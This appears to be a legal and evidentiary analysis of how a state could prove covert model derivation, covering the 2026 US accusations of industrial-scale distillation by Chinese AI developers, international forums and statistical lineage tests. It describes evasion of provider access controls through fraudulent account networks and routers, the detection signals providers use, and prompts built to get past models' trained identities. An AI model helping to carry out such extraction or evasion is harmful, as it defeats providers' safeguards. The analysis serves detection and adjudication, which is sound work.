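# Burden and standard of proof in international disputes over covert model derivation

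## What an accusing state would have to prove, and before whom

Covert model derivation means building an AI model from another model without permission or disclosure. A developer can use the original's weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds, or its outputs, the answers it gives users. Governments began to dispute the practice openly in 2026. In September, US authorities accused Chinese companies of taking from American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials had already told their American counterparts in July that the technique was standard, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. No international court has decided such a dispute, and no treaty in force sets rules for one. The rules of proof therefore have to come from neighbouring fields, chiefly nuclear inspections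 and the case practice of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states.

The accusing state's main difficulty is access to evidence. It can question the suspect model and study the answers, download the weights if the developer has published them, and search its own companies' records for signs of theft or bulk copying. But the accused developer holds the training data, the training logs, the internal messages and usually the weights. Even an innocent developer has reasons to keep these private, because they would show a rival how it builds its models.

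### Weight derivatives and distillation

A weight derivative is a model made by altering another model's weights. Fine-tuning trains the original further on new data, merging combines the weights of two or more models, pruning deletes some of the weights, and quantising rounds them to fewer digits. Most of the pattern in the original weights usually survives these changes. A model trained from scratch starts from random numbers, so two unrelated models do not end up with matching weights even when their designs are the same. Anyone who holds both sets of weights can compare them directly. Theft of unpublished weights may also leave traces where it happened, such as an intrusion or a very large outgoing transfer.

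In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer writes or collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, keeps the useful answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. The teacher's weights never leave its operator's computers, and the student's weights need not resemble them, so an accusing state must rely on other evidence: habits of phrasing or odd mistakes that the student shares with the teacher, the stored answers in the student's training data, and provider logs, which are the teacher's operator's records of accounts, queries and responses.

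A model can derive from one model's weights and another's outputs. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described such a case in a November 2024 paper, summarised by The Straits Times. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 bilingual training examples and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A comparison of weights would tie the resulting model to Qwen but show no link to o1. These researchers published their method, but an investigator would face the same problem if a developer kept the procedure secret.

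### The terms of proof

An ordinary lawsuit illustrates the main legal terms. A van scrapes a parked car, and the car's owner sues the van's owner. She carries the burden of proof, so she loses if the judge cannot decide what happened. She brings a photograph of white paint in the scratch and a neighbour who saw a white van turn into the street. This is circumstantial evidence, facts from which the judge infers the disputed fact. If it is enough for a finding in her favour unless the van's owner rebuts it, she has a prima facie case, and the burden of producing evidence moves to him. He must then answer with evidence, such as a delivery sheet that puts the van across town. The burden of proof stays with her, so he wins if the judge finds both accounts equally likely. The standard of proof is how sure the judge must be, and in an English civil court "more probable than not" is enough. If the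 van has a dashboard camera and its owner refuses to hand over that afternoon's recording, the judge may draw an adverse inference, concluding that the recording would have hurt his case.

The standard of proof determines how heavy the burden is. Kinsch (2009), in *On the Uncertainties Surrounding the Standard of Proof*, adopts an English judge's definition of the standard as the "degree of persuasion which the tribunal must feel" before it treats a fact as having happened, and notes that a higher standard increases the risk of losing for the party with the burden. He also finds that national legal systems disagree about the standard, so a court has no common national rule to apply to a dispute between states. English and American civil courts generally accept a balance of probabilities, while French and German law in principle demands something close to certainty even in civil cases. There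 is more agreement about who bears the burden. Tomka, then a judge of the ICJ and formerly its president, and Proulx report in *The Evidentiary Practice of the World Court* (2015) that the party alleging a fact typically has to prove it there too.

### Five facts

"They copied our model" bundles together several facts, and the evidence for them lies in different hands.

| Fact | Stolen weights | Distillation | Who holds most of the evidence |
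|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the original | An intrusion, or an insider's copy | Accounts, perhaps under false names | The original's developer |
| Collection | The weight files left the developer's systems | Someone gathered answers in bulk | The original's developer (logs); the accused (stored copies) |
| Use in training | Work on the new model started from those weights | The answers went into the training data | The accused |
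| Identity of the resulting model | The model under test came out of that work | The model under test came out of that training | The accused, unless it has published the weights |
| The state's knowledge or involvement | Officials ordered, supported or knew of the theft | Officials ordered, supported or knew of the collection | The accused state |

Proving one of these facts does not prove the next. A company with an account counts as an ordinary customer until someone shows otherwise. A customer that sends a million queries may be running a product or testing the model against its own. Answers from well-known models also circulate widely on the web, so a new model can pick up another model's phrasing even if its developer never collected answers from that model. A developer also trains many models and can change the one behind a public interface without telling anyone, so the accuser has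 to connect the model it tested to the training it complains of.

Doubts about individual facts compound. If a court thought each of the five facts 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the probability of the whole account would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. The accuser would win if the court applied "more probable than not" to each fact separately, but lose if it applied that standard to the whole account. Strong evidence of one fact can help prove others, however. If the suspect's weights match a set that the original's developer never released, the match nearly proves access, collection and use, because it has hardly any innocent explanation. Evidence of distillation rarely establishes so much at once. Logs may be very good proof of collection without showing what the collector did with the answers.

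An accusing state would need separate evidence of the other state's involvement, since a private company's conduct is not automatically attributed to its government. International law attributes it to the state when, for example, the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. There is little public evidence of this for China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and government documents and found, according to The Straits Times, that official policy encourages distillation in manufacturing but does not instruct companies to distil American models. Encouraging a general technique is not the same as ordering its use against a particular foreign firm. Beijing's knowledge may be easier to show, since US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. Beijing has therefore had notice of the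 complaint since at least then, but that does not prove it knew the allegation was true.

How much proof of official involvement an accusing state needs depends on what it claims. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but did not find that Serbia had committed it (Mail & Guardian, *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling*, 2026). Likewise, a claim that a government failed to stop a company would require less proof of official involvement than a claim that it ran the operation, but it would also need a rule that obliged the government to stop the company.

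### From the facts to a breach

An accuser could prove all five facts and still lose, because the conduct might break no rule that binds the accused state. Distillation is not unlawful in itself, and developers widely use it, often on their own models. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) argues that legality depends on how the developer got access to the teacher model and what contracts or statutes allowed it to do with that access.

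The complaint is uncertain even under national law. *From Prompt to Clone* (Philipp, 2026) concludes that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing US law. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* explains that the student model copies behaviour, which copyright does not protect. Trade secret law fits stolen weights much better than it fits answers to paying customers. Guan's 2025 presentation, on the website of DePaul University's law school, says that trade secret law protects weights that their owner keeps secret, but treats reverse engineering through a public interface as presumptively lawful. Researchers at LawAI, a legal research institute, think that distillation as the American companies describe it is very unlikely to support a trade secret claim.

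Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context* describes a contrary theory, in which the secret is everything the model has learned, taken together, and the owner has chosen to expose it only through controlled access. No court appears to have tested this theory on a distilled model, and its weakness is that the distiller receives only what the owner was already selling.

A claim for breach of contract is stronger, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and the Chinese government did not agree to these terms. LawAI also warns that "theft" would have no limit if it covered every breach of terms of service.

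These rules govern disputes between companies. An international court would treat them as facts rather than as law it applies. The ICJ's predecessor held in 1926 that national laws are "merely facts" from the standpoint of international law, and Tomka and Proulx still treat that holding as the basis of the Court's practice. The United States would have to prove an American statute or OpenAI's terms as facts, and show a breach of a treaty or customary international law. No treaty in force bans distillation. If weights were stolen, the accusing state could argue that the intrusion violated its sovereignty, but governments disagree on whether breaking into a computer merely to copy data does so.

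### The possible forums

The ICJ can decide a case only if both states have consented. One way to consent is to deposit a standing declaration with the UN Secretary-General, which commits a state to appear if another state that has made one brings a case against it (ICJ, *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory*, 2022). The UN Treaty Collection's *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, in a copy of July 2024, lists 74 such states. Neither the United States nor China is among them. The United States gave notice in October 1985 that it was terminating its 1946 declaration, and it was still absent from an April 2025 list in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The People's Republic of China informed the UN in December 1972 that it did not recognise the previous Chinese government's 1946 declaration,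 and the UN list shows none from the People's Republic itself.

Since the declarations work only between states that have both made one, the United States could not sue if China alone made a declaration. Even if both did, they could not immediately sue every other state that has one, because some, such as Australia and Canada, exclude claims by a state whose own acceptance is less than twelve months old. An accuser can still send in an application against a state that has not consented, but since 1978, according to the ICJ's handbook, the Court has not entered such an application in its General List of cases unless the other state agrees.

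Two states can also agree to submit a particular dispute to the Court, or a treaty can contain a clause that sends disputes under it there. Myanmar is not on the list of declaring states either, yet on 19 November 2026 the Court held it responsible for genocide in a case that The Gambia had brought seven years earlier. Jurisdiction came from Article IX of the Genocide Convention, as Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) explains. An AI treaty could have such a clause, but the two leading AI powers might not accept it, since both joined the Genocide Convention with reservations to Article IX. On the day of the Myanmar judgment, the presidents of the United States, China and Russia, meeting in Shenzhen, declared that the principle of state consent was "of paramount importance", in a text that Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting;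 Conference on Aging* (2026) reproduces. The declaration is not binding, and they aimed it at the International Criminal Court and "similar bodies" without naming the ICJ, but it gives little reason to expect these governments to accept the Court's jurisdiction.

The United States could bring a claim against China before a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) without further consent, because both are members and members accept the dispute procedure when they join. The claim would have to rest on a WTO agreement, and the nearest provision is Article 39 of the agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS). It obliges members to give holders of secret, commercially valuable information a legal means of stopping others from acquiring or using it dishonestly. Because this duty concerns what a country's law provides, the United States would have to show that Chinese law or Chinese courts offered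 no adequate remedy, and the origin of any particular model would be mostly background. Enforcement is also doubtful. The WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, and a losing party has since been able to block a panel's report by filing an appeal that cannot be heard.

Some treaties have their own inspectorate and council, but nobody has created such a body for AI. Under nuclear safeguards, a state agrees in advance to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its declarations. The inspectors report to a board of member states, which votes. The board can formally decide that a state has failed to meet its obligations, known as a non-compliance finding, without saying that anyone built a weapon, as its dealings with Iran showed. This helps an accuser because a refusal to explain or to open a site can itself be the breach, so the case does not depend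 on proving every step of the suspected conduct. The drawback is that the board's members are governments, whose alliances and interests may affect their votes.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a mechanism for AI-related incidents, with a dialogue to follow in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The announcement did not give the mechanism power to settle disputed facts. An accusing state can also act alone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July 2026 that sanctions and additions to the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties subject to export restrictions, would be "on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale. The United States can impose those measures without China's consent, and it judges the evidence itself.

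## The evidence behind the accusations against Chinese developers

The American accusations of 2026 concern distillation, so the most important evidence is in provider logs. The accusers have mostly published totals and descriptions, not the logs themselves. OpenAI set out its case against DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, in a letter of 12 February to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China. In extracts published by The News, a Pakistani newspaper, OpenAI wrote that accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" were getting past its access restrictions through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests. It also wrote that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek had surprised American developers in early 2025 with R1, a low-cost model that works through problems in steps. OpenAI believed that DeepSeek was now training R1's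 successor on the outputs of American models, as Bloomberg reported in the Taipei Times (2026).

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, or about 1 per cent of the total. In April, Yusuf Mahmood listed similar complaints by Google and xAI in written testimony to the House committee.

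On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memorandum that the government "has information indicating" deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities, principally in China, according to PC Gamer, citing the Financial Times. According to a news report reproduced on longform.social, a State Department cable that month mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and its stated purpose was to warn about distilled models and lay the groundwork for "potential follow-up and outreach".

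The fullest government account is a cybersecurity advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). WaterISAC (2026), the American water sector's security centre, lists it as AA26-251A and dates it to 8 September. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate, since at least late 2024.

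Two days later Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on activity it had disrupted since December 2025. Anthropic now linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. It attributed more than 151 million of them, all between May and July 2026, to Alibaba, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

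Second-hand versions of these statements are often stronger than the originals. Anthropic complained of breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, which Fortune (2026) described as violations of "corporate law". Kratsios wrote of information "indicating" campaigns, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that his memorandum "found" them. A court would want to see the original statements and the records behind them.

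### Query traffic

A provider's log is close to direct proof that the requests arrived. But outsiders have only Anthropic's totals and one sample prompt, which Anthropic says approximates prompts it saw. The sample asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete reasoning. Anthropic accepts that the prompt looks harmless on its own, but says it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

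The suspicion therefore rests on a pattern of which volume is only a small part. The averages below come from dividing Anthropic's published figures, most of which are rounded or minimum values.

| Traffic, as Anthropic describes it | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February disclosure | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | over 151 million | over 3,500 | about 43,000 |
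| Moonshot, one ten-day period in the September report | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |

The accounts attributed to Alibaba averaged roughly 470 exchanges a day, more than anyone would type by hand but easily sent by a program that writes code or answers customers. The Moonshot accounts averaged fewer than six a day, which looks like ordinary subscriber use, so a detector that looked only for heavy use would have missed them. The low average would fit Anthropic's allegation, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, that Moonshot was forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as Kimi's.

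Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several other warning signs the agencies recommended: round-the-clock use without idle periods, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, coordinated behaviour across pools of accounts and sudden changes in identifying data. These signs work well for detecting automated use of shared accounts. A reseller or a company with a busy product could show most of them too, so an accuser would still need the content of the prompts.

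Even the totals are uncertain because of how the traffic reached Claude. Anthropic does not sell access in China, and it says resellers ran large networks of fraudulent accounts to get around the restriction. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic's February post does not explain how it separated the two to reach its figure of 16 million exchanges. If it counted every exchange from a suspect account, the figure includes other customers' traffic. Counting only exchanges that fitted a distillation pattern would make the figure depend on how broadly Anthropic defined that pattern.

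An outside expert with access to the logs could resolve much of this by recounting a random sample of exchanges and having someone label them without knowing which company they were supposed to come from. Some of the traffic went through other companies' cloud platforms, whose operators may hold separate records, so Anthropic might not be the only source of evidence.

### From the accounts to a company

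Anthropic attributed each February campaign to a named developer "with high confidence", based on network addresses, identifying data attached to requests, signs of common infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic used request data to trace them to specific researchers at DeepSeek. For Moonshot, request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on request data and signs of common infrastructure, and compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product roadmap.

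The researchers' names would be strong evidence if a court could see them and learn how Anthropic found them. A shared payment method alone shows only that one person or business, which might be the reseller, paid for several accounts. A name in the request data is stronger evidence, particularly if it recurs with addresses the company is known to use. The accused company could answer that the employee was acting privately, or that someone had copied a public profile. Both answers become less plausible as more employees appear in the data and their requests look like parts of one project.

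Anthropic also reported that when it released a new Claude model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This is weaker evidence than it seems. It shows an organised customer that wanted the newest model, but many legitimate software companies also switch quickly, and Anthropic has not said what share of its ordinary heavy users did the same.

The hidden origin of the requests is also weak evidence of distillation. A Chinese developer that wants Claude only to help its engineers write code would also have to hide its location, because Anthropic will not sell to it openly. The NSA, CISA and FBI themselves wrote that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development. Concealment is good evidence that a user knew about the access restriction, but little evidence that the user was collecting training data.

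The case for attribution is stronger because several American companies have accused the same developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic each traced accounts to DeepSeek from their own logs, they are unlikely to have made the same mistake by chance. But Anthropic says it exchanges technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. If one company wrongly labels a network address as DeepSeek's and passes it on, the others may repeat the error. A court would need to know what each company had found before it received information from the others.

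The government advisory raises the same difficulty because, in its passages on the individual companies, the agencies do not distinguish between what American developers told them and what they learned from their own intelligence. The advisory might independently confirm Anthropic's attribution or partly repeat it. The government could settle this by disclosing its sources, though it would probably object that some are classified.

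### Use in training

Anthropic cannot see what customers do with Claude's answers, so its public case that the answers were used for training is an inference from the prompts. Some prompts support that inference better than others. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A developer training a reasoning model needs those steps, and few other customers who already had the answer would want them in large numbers.

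The same accounts asked Claude to grade responses against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give high-scoring answers, or to compare its own models. Anthropic did not explain in its post how it ruled out the second use. The accounts also sought "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions on dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic wrote that this was "likely" done to train DeepSeek's models to steer away from such subjects, which is more cautious than the "high confidence" it expressed in identifying the company.

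DeepSeek's small share of the February total does not rule out effective distillation. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers needed only 10,750 examples to train Qwen further, and Anthropic attributed more than ten times as many exchanges to DeepSeek. But these counts are weak evidence without the prompts, because a thousand carefully chosen reasoning examples could affect a model more than a million routine replies.

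The NSA, CISA and FBI state as fact, without a word such as "likely", that Moonshot took "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train its Kimi K3 model and used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2. They also name DeepSeek's R1 and V3, MiniMax's M2 and StepFun's Step 4 as models that benefited. These claims are more specific than Anthropic's February post, but the details create other problems.

According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve American models came out after that. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, after the stated period. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but they mention no updates and describe R1 as a model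 from early 2025. DeepSeek's lawyers would use these release dates to challenge the accusation in court.

The list for Moonshot has smaller defects. It includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a licence that lets others build on them, so use of that model would not support a charge of unauthorised access. It also counts Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and "Nano Banana" separately, although the second is Google's nickname for the first. The claim about Kimi K3 is possible but leaves little time, because Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5, its account of the model's abilities and risks, in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 in July. Moonshot could have used the answers in the last stage of training, when relatively few examples can change a model's behaviour, but probably not in the earlier months of basic training. These points do not disprove the main allegation, but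 they make it hard to accept the training link on the agencies' word alone.

Reuters gathered evidence on this link by reviewing Chinese documents, without depending on the American companies' logs (NDTV, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*). In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described using plans written by GPT-4o to train a small model to organise the work of several AI agents. Other records show Chinese companies developing software to automate distillation.

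The Alibaba paper is the best public evidence that a named Chinese developer trained models on the outputs of American ones, because Alibaba's own researchers wrote it. It would also help an accuser show that Alibaba had the skill and a working procedure for doing so. But the paper concerns OpenAI's models in 2025, and it does not show that Alibaba trained on the 151 million Claude exchanges from a year later that are the subject of Anthropic's largest complaint. The earlier work was also not covert, since the researchers published it. A court could reasonably give the paper weight as evidence that some Qwen models were trained on OpenAI outputs, and could also find that it makes the later allegation more plausible.

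Delays to Chinese models are another kind of evidence, because a developer slowed by losing access to American models' answers was probably using those answers to build its own model. In late November, people familiar with Z.AI told Reuters that its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, had missed a planned November release, and one of them said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Another person said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, as The Business Times reports. Kratsios had argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

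This would be important testimony if the sources gave their names and answered questions. Reuters' readers cannot tell what each person saw or whether anyone had a reason to exaggerate. The same people also described a chip shortage, which could explain part of the delay. Z.AI and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

The companies' earlier denials are compatible with some of the alleged conduct. DeepSeek has said its training data came from web crawling and denied that it "intentionally" used synthetic data from OpenAI, according to the report on longform.social. That account fits the presence of many ChatGPT answers in its data if DeepSeek gathered them from other people's web pages. But it conflicts with OpenAI's claim that employees wrote code to collect the answers, a dispute that records could resolve. Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in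 July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, which could be true even if Moonshot also trained the model on Claude's answers.

### The released models

Outsiders can examine a released model without the accused company's help, so this link is in principle the easiest to check. A team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested several Chinese models with prompts designed to get past the identity each model had learned to give. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Claude and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. The researchers were not working for an American competitor, which makes the result more credible than a similar one from Anthropic. But the answers show only that traces of American models reached the training data, which could have happened through text on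 the web. Statistical tests are designed to find less obvious traces, but they can also flag an unrelated model.

Moonshot's alleged forwarding of requests would complicate any such test. An investigator might question Kimi through Moonshot's website and receive a reply that Claude had written. The reply would match Claude even if nobody had trained Kimi on Claude's outputs. The investigator could avoid this mistake by testing published weights on their own computer, provided the weights are those of the disputed model. According to ThePrint, Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek kept the forwarded answers as training data, but forwarding alone would not prove that separate claim.

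A model's performance is poor evidence of its origin. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, concluded from the February disclosures that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. NDTV reported that two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this and pointed to advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Testing these explanations would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers and comparing the results, which the accused developers are best placed to do but have little reason to attempt.

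The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired by distillation. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 had already limited the figure to the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. Because DeepSeek disclosed these omissions, the incomplete figure is not evidence of hidden distillation either.

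### The Chinese government's knowledge and its replies

The NSA, CISA and FBI made their most cautious claim about the Chinese government, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The American intelligence community's standard for analysts assigns "likely" a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. If the agencies used the word in that sense, they left at least a one-in-five chance that Beijing did not know. Knowing about the practice is also much less than controlling it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* summarises the American position as being that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it.

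The documents that Reuters reviewed support the claim that Chinese authorities encouraged distillation, but not that they directed it. In January 2026, eight Chinese agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing, including guidance that supports model training, fine-tuning and distillation for industrial uses. Shanghai and Shenzhen have encouraged techniques that reduce computing needs. A factory could follow the agencies' guidance by distilling a Chinese model rather than a foreign one.

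One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had in recent months asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection for training begins. If that is true, the ministry knew by the autumn of 2026 that developers were worried about the question, and perhaps that some were collecting. The request also suggests that the developers were not following orders, since a company told to collect would have less need to ask whether it was allowed. But the request is not evidence of what officials knew in late 2024, when the agencies say the campaigns began.

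Chinese officials have publicly rejected the accusations. The Chinese Embassy in Washington called the White House's April claims "baseless", according to GMA News, and "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Beijing also rejected the September advisory, The Next Web reported. An unnamed US official cited by NDTV said that at the Chengdu talks, held in private, Chinese officials defended distillation but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, without making any concrete commitment. China's Cyberspace Administration did not respond to Reuters.

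These responses are compatible, but they would lead to different trials. If China denied that its companies collected the data, the United States would need its providers' logs. If China accepted the collection and argued only that it was lawful, much of the factual dispute would disappear and the case would depend on when collection becomes theft. An anonymous summary of a private meeting is too weak to count as an admission that the companies collected the data, but it suggests that Beijing might prefer to argue about the law than the facts. The embassy's reply also shows that the government knew of the American complaint by April, three months before Chengdu.

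American developers can be accused of double standards. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission, and that companies across the industry distil other models for legitimate purposes. The agencies acknowledge that distillation is legitimate and useful, but object to its scale, its targets and the evasion of access controls. The double-standards argument could weaken a claim that all unauthorised training is theft, but it is irrelevant to whether DeepSeek's employees ran the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic traced to them.

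### Sanctions

The United States can punish a company on much less evidence than a court would require. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, Kratsios's April memorandum proposed exploring measures to hold foreign actors accountable. Bessent's July warning made sanctions and the Entity List the obvious candidates. For a listing, US export regulations require "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company is acting, or poses a significant risk of acting, against American security or foreign policy interests. Account records that point to a company's employees could meet that test even if nobody could show which model those employees trained. Officials would not have to prove that distillation is illegal, because the test concerns American interests.

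The latest chip restriction is based on computing power, so the United States can limit what Moonshot and other Chinese developers use without proving that they copied anything. The Commerce Department rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires licences for large amounts of advanced computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The threshold is roughly the capacity of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, and operators that already provided such services have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to The Business Times. Moonshot rents much of its computing power overseas and expects the time between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses all of that access.

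## What statistical tests of model lineage can prove

A lineage test measures how closely a suspect model resembles the model it allegedly came from, and compares this with the resemblance expected between unrelated models. The result can help an accuser prove that the developer used the original model in training, and which model resulted. It has no bearing on whether the developer had permission or whether a government was involved.

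### From an accusation to a p-value

The tester starts with the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the suspect model is unrelated to the original. The tester then picks a score that should be higher if the accusation is true, such as the share of prompts on which both models predict the same next word, and calculates the p-value, which is how often an unrelated model would score at least as high as the suspect did. If the p-value is below a threshold chosen beforehand, often 0.05 or 0.01, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

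In *Poster*, a short preliminary study of distillation, Chen and Du (2026) train models that never see the teacher's answers to calculate the p-value. They count how many of these models match the teacher at least as closely as the suspect does, add one, and divide by the number of models plus one. With 50 such models and none matching as closely as the suspect, the p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. If four matched that closely, it would be 5/51, or about 0.10.

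The tester calculates a p-value by assuming that the accused is innocent, so a p-value of 0.02 does not mean that the accused has a 2 per cent chance of being innocent. If an agency tests 1,000 models, none of which derives from the original, and flags every model with a p-value of 0.02 or less, it will flag about 20. An official who took 0.02 for the chance of innocence would wrongly accuse the developers of all the flagged models.

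A small p-value is evidence only against the null hypothesis the tester chose. If none of the comparison models trained on AI-written text, a suspect model may stand out from them even if it trained on a different company's chatbot and not the complainant's. The tester would then be right to reject the null hypothesis, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the suspect trained on the complainant's model.

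### Tests for weight derivatives

Developers usually shuffle their training data into a random order. A model remembers the examples it saw late in training slightly better than those it saw early, and traces of this pattern survive fine-tuning. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, turned this into a test of descent. The original's developer samples its own training examples, measures how probable the suspect model finds each one, and checks whether the suspect finds the later examples more probable. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so the tester can correct for this with an unrelated reference model. The score for each example is then

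log (probability under the suspect ÷ probability under the reference model),

and the test statistic is the rank correlation between these scores and the training order. It should be close to zero for an unrelated suspect and positive for a descendant.

The test is persuasive because the order was random. A rival model trained on the same documents would have received them in a different order, so shared data cannot produce the correlation. Kuditipudi and colleagues demonstrated this with two models from Pythia, a family of research models whose training data and order are public. The two had trained on nearly the same text, but the model whose order they were testing showed a clear correlation and the other showed almost none. If the developer did shuffle the data, the p-value is exact.

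The researchers then tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another open research family, with between 1 and 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from small Pythia derivatives whose fine-tuning had obscured their descent but also made them much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also indicated, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that one widely used Pythia model had been trained on a different version of the dataset from the one its documentation names, which is probably an error in the documentation.

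The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the tester needs a lot of text. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 5 million for OLMo. The tester also needs the suspect model's probabilities for each text, but if a public interface returns only words, the tester can estimate the probabilities from the words the model predicts and still get low p-values. The test is much weaker if the tester has only text that the suspect model generated earlier. One version then needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred, but it requires retraining the last part of the original model on reshuffled data, and in experiments with very small models it failed once the other side had fine-tuned on 1 per cent as many documents as the original training run used.

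This test would suit a theft of unpublished weights, since a company knows its own training order. But the accused would object that the accuser supplied the order. A dishonest accuser could query the suspect model, sort some documents by the probabilities it returned, and present the result as its own training order. A court would want a copy of the order that an independent party had held since before the suspect model appeared. The accuser may also be reluctant to reveal its training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only a harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

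An accuser without the training order can compare the two models' outputs. In 2025, Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena published a test that does this using only queries to both models. It uses multiple hypothesis testing, which requires stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons grows, because more comparisons make a coincidental match more likely.

The best figures for this test come from *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which covered 176 models from 16 families, each made up of one base model and the models others had made from it. The test found 146 of the 160 true descendants and raised one false alarm in 2,400 unrelated pairs, apparently formed by pairing each descendant with the 15 base models of the other families. These results are very good, but Li and colleagues took the family relationships from developers' declarations on Hugging Face, the main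 site for publishing model weights. Developers who declare a model's parent have no reason to disguise the relationship, so a covert derivative may be harder to find than the descendants in this sample.

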